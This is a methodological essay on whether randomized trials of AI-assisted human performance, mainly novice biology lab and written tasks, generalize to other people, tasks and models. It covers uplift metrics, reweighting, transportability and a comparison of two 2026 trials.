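# External validity of controlled experiments on AI-assisted human performance

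## What experiments on AI-assisted people measure

A controlled experiment on AI-assisted performance gives some people access to an AI system, withholds it from others, and compares how well the two groups do the same task. Researchers have run such experiments on programmers, law students and people with almost no laboratory experience. Most readers want to know what the results imply for people who were not in the study. A company wants to know about its own staff, and a government may want to know about someone planning an attack, whom no researcher could recruit. The external validity of a result, including a finding of no effect, is the degree to which it holds for other people, tasks, tools, settings or times.

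### Random assignment and uplift

People who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. They may be keener, or already better at the task, so comparing users with non-users would mix these differences with the effect of the AI. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the AI. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, which matters less as the groups get larger. If the group with AI does clearly better at the end, access to the AI is the likely reason. The experiment measures the effect of access rather than use, because some people who receive a chatbot barely open it and their results still count.

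The control arm is the group that works without the AI system under study, though it rarely works without any help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The trial therefore measured what the models added to search engines and videos. Other studies give their control arms human experts or rival software, which changes what the result means. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, report one practitioner's point that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot compares one tool with another.

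*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding an arm in which the AI attempts the task alone. Without that arm, researchers cannot tell whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

Uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. Usage varies. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reserved "human uplift evaluations" for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, contrasts this with the research organisation RAND, which counts any gain in human performance, and with OpenAI, which has used the word for gains of one model version over another, with no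 people involved. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because "uplift" suggests improvement, and there may be none.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives 200 office workers an hour to find a hidden error in a spreadsheet. The researcher randomly assigns 100 of them to use a chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 to use the internet alone. Thirty people with the chatbot find the error, compared with twenty without it. The baseline rate is the control arm's success rate, 20 percent. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, or 30/20 = 1.5. The difference in percentage points is 30 − 20 = 10. If only three people with the chatbot and two without it had succeeded, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be one percentage point, so a reader given only one of these figures should calculate the other.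 Either figure can change among people with a different baseline rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks with different scoring. It breaks down when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is then zero. They think the resulting infinity deserves the closest scrutiny and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable. Drawing that conclusion from a small study seems premature. If the true success rate without AI were 14 percent, a control arm of twenty people would still have no successes about one time in twenty.

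A statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect, though readers of these trials easily confuse the two. In the spreadsheet example, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher would have to report no statistically significant effect, even though it also includes a doubling of the success rate.

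Methodologists disagree about statistical testing in these studies. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, and they want any claim of safety to rest on a test showing that the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. *Principles and Guidelines* is more concerned about false positives in a young field and recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05. With the same number of participants, the stricter threshold means more missed effects, so the two recommendations are in tension. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial run of its protocol with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies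 and that they should aim to describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions help a reader judge whether an effect would recur elsewhere, but they cannot replace a comparison of success rates with and without AI, because watching people succeed with AI does not show how many would have succeeded anyway.

### Internal, construct and external validity

The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from psychology and the evaluation of social programmes. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments, define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It belongs to conclusions and never to designs, so that a single trial can support one conclusion well and another badly. They distinguish four types. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together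 at all, and how strongly, which was the trouble with the wide interval above. The remaining three matter more for the present subject:

- Internal validity concerns whether the observed link between treatment and outcome is causal, for the treatment and outcome as the study actually handled them.
- Construct validity concerns the step from the particular people, settings, treatments and measures in a study to the general concepts they stand for.
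- External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds over variation in people, settings, treatments and measures.

A study can have internal validity but lack construct validity, producing what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". For example, suppose a trial randomly assigns analysts to write reports with or without a chatbot, and the graders reward fluent prose. Scores rise because of the chatbot, but if the researchers set out to measure reasoning, they have measured something else.

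A trial can also measure the right outcome but lose its causal comparison. Suppose a trial of laboratory work counts participants as successful only if they make a finished product that experts have checked, which is as close to practical ability as a measure can get. If many people in the control arm start consulting a chatbot on their phones halfway through, both arms have AI, and the gap between them shrinks regardless of how useful AI is. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more cheating in such trials than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug.

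A study with sound randomisation and realistic tasks may still lack external validity. One researcher they interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Such a trial can establish what AI does for law students, but not whether a lawyer with fifteen years of practice would gain more or less. The lawyer may gain less because they have less to learn, or more because they are quicker to spot a bad answer.

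Construct validity and external validity are easy to confuse. If a study uses biology undergraduates as "novices", construct validity concerns whether they count as novices, while external validity concerns whether an effect found among them would also appear among novices who are older, angrier and working alone. Generalising can also mean moving from many people to a few, as when an employer reads a trial of 5,000 workers and wonders whether its result would hold in one department.

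Design choices that strengthen one kind of validity usually weaken another. Shadish and colleagues note that random assignment often helps internal validity and hampers external validity, and that a more varied group of participants makes the findings broader but the statistics noisier. Paskov and colleagues observe that long AI trials in realistic settings give participants more opportunity to share tips across arms or break the rules, while short, tightly supervised trials protect the causal comparison but don't resemble ordinary use of AI.

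### Why developers and governments run these trials

Most tests of AI involve no users. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model answers on its own, which makes it easy to repeat with each new model. For some years, models did worse than experts on biology questions, and developers could cite the scores as evidence that the risk was low. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the organisers of the Active Site trial explains why this argument no longer holds. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score is much harder to interpret than a low one, because a model that answers correctly may still be unable to help a beginner carry out the work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues start from the same gap in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,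 In Silico Biology Tasks*, noting that models keep improving on biology benchmarks but that it remains unclear whether novices who use them do better than novices with the internet.

Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, also does not measure how much the model adds to what people can do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, and rarely test what a determined person could have done with a search engine. Yet developers' promises concern that comparison. OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards biological threats, and Anthropic to identifying whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. A trial with a control arm is the most direct way to test whether a model gives such help.

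Governments have also adopted human uplift studies. The EU's code of practice for AI providers names them, along with benchmarks and red teaming, as ways to analyse serious risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That sentence describes only the participants who had AI, so a reader also needs the control group's success rate to calculate uplift.

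Trials are slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Trial results therefore tend to describe models that many users have already stopped using. METR's account proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks used between them.

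Many of these trials also measure only one step in the longer chain that a person would have to complete. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, so they substitute a proxy task, a safe one that is supposed to draw on similar abilities. There is also a practical limit, since a real attacker could proceed in many ways and a study can examine only a few. In early work with the security firm Trail of Bits, the AI Safety Institute divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. The scores relied on experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working without AI, so they suggested where uplift might occur but did not measure it. The Active Site trial did have a control arm, but according to METR's account it directly addressed only one threat, that of a novice using AI to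 do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on unstudied ones. Similarly, finding uplift on one step does not establish whether there is uplift on the others.

### What practitioners report

Published reports of trials include little about what went wrong in running them, and some trials are never published. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run such trials, out of 53 they approached. RAND published the first version of their findings in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The interviews covered 16 studies, nine of which were already public and three of which would probably never be, for proprietary or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. Seven studies aimed at least partly to assess worst-case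 misuse by an attacker.

Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, which is too small to reliably detect any but large effects. If a trial splits 110 people evenly and 20 percent of the control arm succeed, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 45 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Most studies also recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, so even the large samples do not necessarily represent a wider population.

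The May 2026 revision groups the practitioners' complaints into nine difficulties and classifies each by the type of validity it threatens. It lists five as threats to external validity.

The most obvious difficulty is recruitment. Malicious actors do not volunteer for experiments, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints. Another difficulty is AI literacy, the skill of getting useful work out of a model. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning the tool. Expectancy is also a difficulty, because participants know whether they have a chatbot. Their results partly reflect what they believe AI can do, and those beliefs vary between groups and over time. Some researchers would remove this influence if they could,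 while others regard it as part of how people really use AI.

Poor documentation is another obstacle, because readers cannot judge how far a result extends without knowing the test conditions. One expert could not tell from developers' published model reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a planning exercise. The last of the five obstacles is interpreting results across models and time. One practitioner distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Studies tend to conflate the two. A trial measures current use, but decisions about releasing a model often depend on how well people would use it after practice.

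The researchers assigned the marks by their own judgement, as they acknowledge, and one mark looks doubtful. They list unrealistic tasks under construct validity alone, but a practitioner working on a cybersecurity study asked who would care about uplift on a task unlike the real one. That concern is at least as much about external validity. The sample is also limited, since fourteen of the sixteen experts worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that matter most. The interviews are most useful as a list of what can go wrong. They do not measure how far each difficulty shifts a result, or in which direction.

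How far an experiment's findings apply beyond its participants depends on its design. The designers decide who and what the experiment should represent, who takes part, which tasks they do, how success is measured, how much time and how many attempts they get, and how the people, tools and models are prepared.

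## Stating what the result is supposed to represent

A trial's result applies at least to the people who took part, but a reader who sees the result first can easily come to believe that it also applies to the people they care about. It is safer to write down the target before reading the result. The target is the people, task, AI system, other resources, time and outcome about which the reader wants to draw a conclusion. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2016) argues that researchers should also define their target in advance, because otherwise almost any estimate can pass as correct for some population. Without a defined target, nobody can tell whether two trials with conflicting results contradict each other or are both right about different people.

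### Writing down the target

Suppose a company that publishes its accounts is worried about short-sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. It reads the spreadsheet trial described above to learn whether chatbots will help these investors find mistakes in its figures.

| Part of the target | What the company wants to know about | What the trial studied |
|---|---|---|
| People | Short-sellers who use chatbots every day | Office workers |
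| Task | Finding any serious mistake in hundreds of files | Finding one hidden error in one file |
| AI system | The best model on sale, linked to the firm's own software | One chatbot |
| Other resources | Colleagues, paid databases and the internet | The internet |
| Time | Weeks | One hour |
| Outcome | Finding a mistake before the company corrects it | Finding the error |

Every row differs, so the company should next write beside each one whether the difference would probably raise or lower the effect, and why. This will be hard for some rows. Weeks of work might lower the effect by letting short-sellers without a chatbot catch up, or raise it by letting those with one check files they would never have opened. If the company cannot decide the direction for such a row, it should treat the ten-point gain as a finding about office workers and look for other evidence about short-sellers.

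The list of parts adapts an older scheme by the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who described every experiment by its units (usually people), treatments, outcomes and settings. He distinguished the particular cases in a study from the wider range that the research question covers, and also from cases outside anything the study observed. The short-sellers belong to this last group. Cronbach's scheme is useful because critics of a trial tend to ask only whether its participants were typical. Typical participants are little help if nobody would choose the chatbot that was tested or cares about the outcome that was measured.

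*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a fill-in sentence for the study's side of the comparison. For the spreadsheet trial, it would read roughly like this: among office workers looking for one error in one file, access to a chatbot changed the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (from −2 to +22), compared with the internet alone, over one hour. According to the guidelines, a claim that does not fit this form is probably an overreach. "Chatbots help people check accounts" does not fit because it omits the comparison, the period and the size of the effect. The template has no separate blank for the participants' experience with AI, which belongs in the description of the population and is easy to forget there.

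The target should also specify whether it concerns access to AI or use of it. Suppose that 60 percent of the people in an AI arm open the chatbot, and that access raises the arm's success rate by 6 points. If access made no difference to the people who ignored the chatbot, and nobody in the control arm used one, the whole gain came from the 60 percent, who gained 6/0.6 = 10 points on average. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the 6-point figure, since some staff will ignore the chatbot too. The 10-point figure is closer for a person who is certain to use it, but it may not apply to the people who ignored the chatbot. As Deaton and Cartwright point out, people act partly in their own interest, so those who decline a treatment may well have less to gain from it.

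### Skill now and skill after practice

A target defined only as "people using this model" doesn't specify when they are using it. The practitioner who complained that studies conflate present skill with skill after years of practice was describing two targets that need different evidence. To measure present skill, researchers can recruit people with today's usual range of experience. To measure skill after years of practice, they need people who already have the experience that others will have later, or some way to give participants that experience.

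Both ways of getting the second answer have a weakness. Experienced users chose to practise, perhaps because they had a talent for it, so their results may overstate how much practice would help everyone else. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to training, but an afternoon's course is a poor substitute for three years of daily use.

The comparison also changes over those years. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's "boiling frog" worry that as AI spreads into everyday tools and freely available models improve, the reference point rises, and small gains over it can hide a large change in what people can do. Suppose the success rate today is 20 percent with ordinary tools and 30 percent with a new model, and some years later the figures are 40 and 50 percent. The gain is ten points in both trials, but people with the latest AI now succeed 50 percent of the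 time, compared with 20 percent for people with ordinary tools in the first trial. A reader worried about how many people can do something dangerous should therefore include the success rate with AI in the written outcome, alongside the gain over the control arm.

### Effect modifiers and reweighting

An effect modifier is a feature of people or conditions that changes the size of the AI's effect. Practice with AI is a likely one. If a modifier is more common in the target than in the study, the average effect will differ between them, even when the AI helps any given kind of person by the same amount in both.

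Reweighting corrects for such a difference. The researcher divides the participants into groups by the modifier, estimates the effect within each group, and averages the groups in the proportions found in the target:

Target effect = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the target × the effect in that group)

Suppose that 80 percent of a study's participants have little practice with AI and gain 2 percentage points from it, while the practised 20 percent gain 15 points. The study's average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 points. In a target population that is 10 percent unpractised and 90 percent practised, the average effect is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.7 points. Applying the study's average to that population would understate the effect by about two-thirds.

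The calculation assumes that the trial is internally valid. It also assumes that the effect within each group is the same in the target as in the study, which in practice means that researchers have measured every modifier whose distribution differs between the two. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) calls this probably the most important assumption. Every kind of person in the target must also have had some chance of being in the study, a condition that *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) calls overlap.

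The assumption about modifiers fails whenever an important modifier was not measured. In AI trials, motivation is an obvious candidate for such a modifier. A practised volunteer who wants the participation fee may stop after the chatbot's second wrong answer, while an equally practised person with a grudge keeps going. Reweighting by practice does not correct for this difference. Deaton and Cartwright see no reason to expect that reweighting by only some of the relevant factors will give a useful correction.

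Researchers who suspect a missing modifier can still work out how much it would have to matter to change their conclusion. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes methods that don't require detailed knowledge of the modifier, and illustrates them with a trial of heart surgery. In a simple version, the researcher adds an unknown amount, *d*, to the effect in every group, so the estimate of 13.7 points becomes 13.7 + *d*. If *d* could plausibly lie anywhere between −5 and +10, the effect in the target lies between 8.7 and 23.7 points. A government that would restrict a model only if the effect exceeded 20 points then has to decide whether motivation could plausibly add more than 6.3 points. Researchers cannot settle that with this method, but they can use it to give people who disagree about motivation a specific number to debate.

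Overlap fails when a group in the target is absent from the study. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of an all-female trial, which cannot predict a treatment's effect on men if the effect varies by sex. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) states the equivalent rule for modifiers measured on a scale: the target's values must lie within the trial's range. If the study above had included no practised users, the effect in the target would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × the unknown effect on practised users. If other evidence showed that practised people succeed 30 percent of the time without AI, that unknown effect could be anything from −30 to +70 points, and the effect in the target anything from −26.8 to +63.2 points. Recruiting more unpractised people would not narrow that range.

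A group that is present but small causes a milder version of the same problem. If a fifth of the participants in a 110-person trial were practised, each arm would contain eleven of them. If their success rates were 30 percent without AI and 45 percent with it, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 15-point gain would extend roughly 40 points in each direction. Reweighting to the target would give this imprecise estimate nine-tenths of the weight. Researchers who know their target beforehand can avoid the problem by recruiting more people from the groups that matter to it.

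### What transportability adds

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on generalising from experiments consists mainly of "threats", or accounts of what might go wrong. The practitioners' list of difficulties in AI trials consists of such threats. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted "licenses to transport", assumptions that, if true, would justify applying a result to a new population. They suspect that researchers prefer to cite threats because it looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism.

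Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, researchers can reweight the result by age with the formula above. Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded only language skill, which is related to age but does not itself affect the outcome. Its distribution differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers really are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the right calculation depends on why the populations differ.

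Researchers can make the same mistake in AI trials, because skill is hard to measure and frequency of use is easy. Suppose that skilled users gain 15 points and unskilled users gain 2, but the researchers record only whether people use a chatbot every day. In the study, 80 percent of daily users are skilled, so daily users gain an average of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4 points. In the target population, many people talk to chatbots every day for company and only 30 percent of daily users are skilled, so their average gain is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.9 points. Reweighting by daily use would put their average gain at 12.4 points, and the researchers could not detect the error from the usage records.

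Reweighting also goes wrong if the groups depend on something that AI itself changes. If a chatbot keeps people working longer, for example, grouping participants by hours worked and comparing the arms within each group removes part of the benefit being measured. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple reweighting formula does not hold for such variables, and that any replacement needs further assumptions. Forming groups from characteristics recorded before random assignment avoids this problem, because AI cannot have changed them.

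Their general method uses a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The researcher marks each variable that may come about differently in the two populations. Before collecting any data, the researcher can then apply a set of rules to determine whether a trial, combined with observations of the target population, would be enough to calculate the effect there. Leaving a variable unmarked makes the substantial claim that it comes about in the same way in both populations. In the example of practised users, marking only practice implies that equally practised people respond alike in both populations. A reader who thinks that motivated people respond differently must also mark success, and reweighting by practice is then no longer enough. If every variable is marked, nothing learned in the study can transfer.

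This makes an argument about external validity much easier to follow, because two people who disagree can find the mark they disagree about. The mathematics cannot settle who is right, because Pearl and Bareinboim assume that we already know which mechanisms the populations share. They admit that this knowledge is more demanding than what we need to draw a causal diagram of one population.

### Ratios, differences and baseline rates

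So far the effects have been differences in percentage points, but carrying over a risk ratio instead can give a very different prediction. Suppose 20 percent of a study's control arm succeed and 28 percent of the AI arm do. The difference is 8 points and the risk ratio is 1.4. If we assume the AI caused nobody to fail, then one in ten of the people who would have failed without it succeeded with it (8 out of 80). All three descriptions are correct for the study, but they give different predictions for a target with a different baseline rate.

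| Success without AI in the target | With AI, if the ratio stays at 1.4 | With AI, if the difference stays at 8 points | With AI, if one in ten failures becomes a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 13% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| 80% | Impossible (112%) | 88% | 82% |

At a baseline of 5 percent, which is closer to the hard tasks that worry governments, the highest prediction is about twice the lowest. Having no units does not make the ratio more stable. Deaton and Cartwright make this point about elasticities, the unitless measures of how strongly demand responds to prices or incomes. Economists have long estimated elasticities in one setting and used them in another, although nothing guarantees that they stay the same.

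The choice of scale also determines what counts as an effect modifier. With a constant ratio of 1.4, people who start at 5 percent gain 2 points and people who start at 50 percent gain 20, so whatever distinguishes these groups modifies the difference but not the ratio. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that the characteristics researchers must measure to generalise a result depend on the scale they choose. They find that only the difference separates the effect from the baseline rate both within groups and overall, whether the outcome is a yes or no or a score. This is a good reason to use differences when reweighting, but real differences need not stay constant across baselines. A group that starts at 95 percent, for example, cannot gain 8 points.

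A reader who needs a ratio for the target should reweight the success rates of the two arms separately and then divide. In the earlier example of practised and unpractised users, suppose that AI raises success from 1 to 3 percent among the unpractised and from 30 to 45 percent among the practised. In the study, the overall rates are 6.8 percent without AI and 11.4 percent with it, a difference of 4.6 points and a ratio of about 1.7. In the target, they are 27.1 and 40.8 percent, a difference of 13.7 points and a ratio of about 1.5. The difference is about three times as large in the target but the ratio is smaller, so one reader could report that AI matters more there and another that it matters less. Reweighting the arms separately also requires a stronger assumption, because each group's success rates with and without AI must match between study and target, not only the difference between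 those rates.

Knowing how the AI helps can guide the choice of scale. If a chatbot supplies a missing fact to a fixed share of the people who would otherwise be stuck, the share of failures it prevents should be fairly stable. If success requires a good attempt followed by luck, and the chatbot produces 40 percent more good attempts, the ratio of success rates with and without the chatbot is more likely to be stable, until success rates approach their ceiling.

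### Whether randomisation justifies the transfer

Deaton and Cartwright argue that even well-done random assignment does not justify applying an average effect elsewhere. They compare such an effect to average income in the United States in 2013, which is a real and useful number but shouldn't be taken as the average for Wyoming or for 2014. A cause generally needs other conditions, which they call support factors, to produce its effect. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring and tinder. Similarly, a chatbot's correct advice helps only if a person asks for it, recognises that it is correct and has the means to follow it. If a new population has a different mixture of these factors, the average effect will also differ.

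Even repeated trials may not show that a result will hold elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, and is wrong on the morning he wrings her neck. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have led her to the same belief. Similarly, if several trials find that AI does not help novices but nobody knows why, the finding may not hold for the next model or a more persistent user. Reweighting does not solve this problem either, because it requires a correct list of the factors that change the effect, and the great attraction of randomisation was that researchers did not need one.

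Knowing the mechanism behind a result can justify applying it elsewhere, which randomisation cannot do. Suppose a trial finds no effect, and the transcripts show that the chatbot gave sound advice which participants failed to recognise. The finding should not reassure anyone about practised users, who would probably have recognised the advice. If instead participants failed because their hands were unsteady, and no advice could have helped, the finding applies more securely to other beginners, including those who are excellent with chatbots. Deaton and Cartwright accept this reasoning and urge researchers to discover why a treatment works as well as whether it does. They object to people skipping that step. It remains uncertain how well anyone understands the mechanisms of AI assistance, and the evidence so far seems thin.

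Researchers can also easily invent explanations after seeing the results, and Deaton and Cartwright warn that such "fairy stories" can account for almost any difference between trials. Researchers can guard against this by naming the suspected support factor in advance and varying it. If they think practice is the factor, they can randomly assign training as well as AI and check whether AI helps the trained people more. But detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size.

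Some conclusions do not require a result to generalize beyond the trial's participants. If a developer claims that its model cannot help any novice with a certain task, one sound trial in which novices do better with the model refutes the claim, however unusual those novices were. A trial that finds no benefit cannot establish the claim on its own, because the claim also covers novices who were not in the trial.

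## Choosing tasks and measures of success

In February 2026, two research teams published trials of whether AI helps novices with biology. Both used models from around mid-2025 and gave their control groups internet access. One trial tested hands-on laboratory work and found no significant effect on its main measure. The other had people answer questions and write code, and found that AI more than tripled their accuracy. The trials differ in too many other ways for this contrast alone to show that AI helps people think about biology but not do laboratory work.

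### Two trials of mid-2025 models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran with 153 novices. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of genetic material. The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, a core sequence that resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic code.

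The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors then checked each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which arm it came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people finished, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

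The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and significant. But the comparison that includes everyone is more trustworthy, because people dropped out after random assignment and AI may have influenced who stayed.

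After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the raw ratio is 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because it also uses results from the tasks on which the AI arm did better. These two estimates for the same outcome fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither is precise enough to show whether AI raises or lowers the success rate.

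Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks from eight benchmarks, all of which could be done entirely on a computer. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. Each of them alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. This let the researchers compare each person's performance with and without AI, but anything a person learned from AI on one question could help them on the next question without it. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did a single task.

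Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5 percent success rate means odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of 18 percent. The risk ratio, which compares the success rates directly, is about 3.5.

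Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. That comparison favors the novices because they could spend up to 90 minutes on most of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30.

The two trials differ in at least twelve ways:

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
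| Work | Laboratory tasks | Written answers and programming |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 mostly from non-scientific subjects, 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Assignment | Random, one arm per person | Fixed alternation for the 10, random for the 47 |
| Experience with AI | Four-hour course for everyone | Some had tested language models before |
| AI system | Models from three companies, with safety classifiers off | Mainly models from the same companies, plus an automated research tool, with safeguards on |
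| Control arm | Internet, with AI and contact with other people blocked | Internet, with AI forbidden but not fully blocked |
| Time | 156 hours for all tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Attempts | Unlimited | One final answer, with a best guess every half hour |
| Pay | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the study | Hourly, mostly with no reward for performance |
| Guidance | Goals only | A key research paper for the longest task |
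| Scoring | Physical samples against a set standard | Answers and code against a key or rubric |
| Main figure | Risk ratio for three tasks together | Odds ratio across all benchmarks |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast. For example, participants who had tested language models before may have benefited more from them. The results also may not conflict. If the true risk ratio for the core sequence were at the top of its interval, about 17 percent of people with AI would have finished, and the odds ratio would be about 3, which is above the lower end of the interval that Zhang and colleagues report (2.63).

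Comparing tasks within the laboratory trial is more informative, because the people and the models were the same. The AI arm was 13.6 percentage points ahead at growing cells and 2.8 points behind at assembling DNA. According to Hong and colleagues, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, while the DNA task needed exact recommendations that the models often got wrong. This suggests the task matters, but the confidence intervals for the two tasks overlap, and participants chose which tasks to spend their time on. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one pool both to a kind of task and to working with or without AI.

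### Written answers or executed work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large effect on written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in a laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If 10 percent of the control group had written a feasible plan, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34 percent of the AI group had, about 3.4 times the control group's rate. If 50 percent of the control group had, the AI group's rate would be 82 percent, about 1.6 times as high. AISI does not give the control group's success rate, so readers cannot work out how much more likely AI made success.

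Written tasks are cheap, quick and safe. The ten people in the written part of Zhang and colleagues' trial worked through about 200 questions, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks to cover five tasks. Written tasks also let researchers ask about work that would be too dangerous to carry out.

Plan quality is a limited measure of success because a good plan is useless to someone who cannot follow it. AISI scores AI-written plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the plan lacks an essential part, and has had some of the plans carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. This is good evidence that a high-scoring plan is workable, but a novice might still be unable to carry it out.

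Suppose that AI raises the share of novices who write a workable plan from 20 to 54 percent, an odds ratio of 4.7, and that one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out in the laboratory. Final success then rises from 2 to 5.4 percent. The risk ratio is 2.7 for both outcomes, but the difference shrinks from 34 percentage points to 3.4. In a trial with 76 people in each arm, that would mean one or two successes without AI and about four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A large effect on written plans is therefore compatible with no detectable effect in the laboratory. The risk ratio would also shrink if the people who needed AI to write a workable plan were worse at carrying it out than those who didn't.

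A written answer may also measure the model more than the person. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer and more often formatted as step-by-step lists, and they infer that many contained text written by the model. Models working alone often outscored the people using them, so copying would often have raised people's scores. Someone who copies a correct answer without understanding it gets full marks but may get stuck when something goes wrong.

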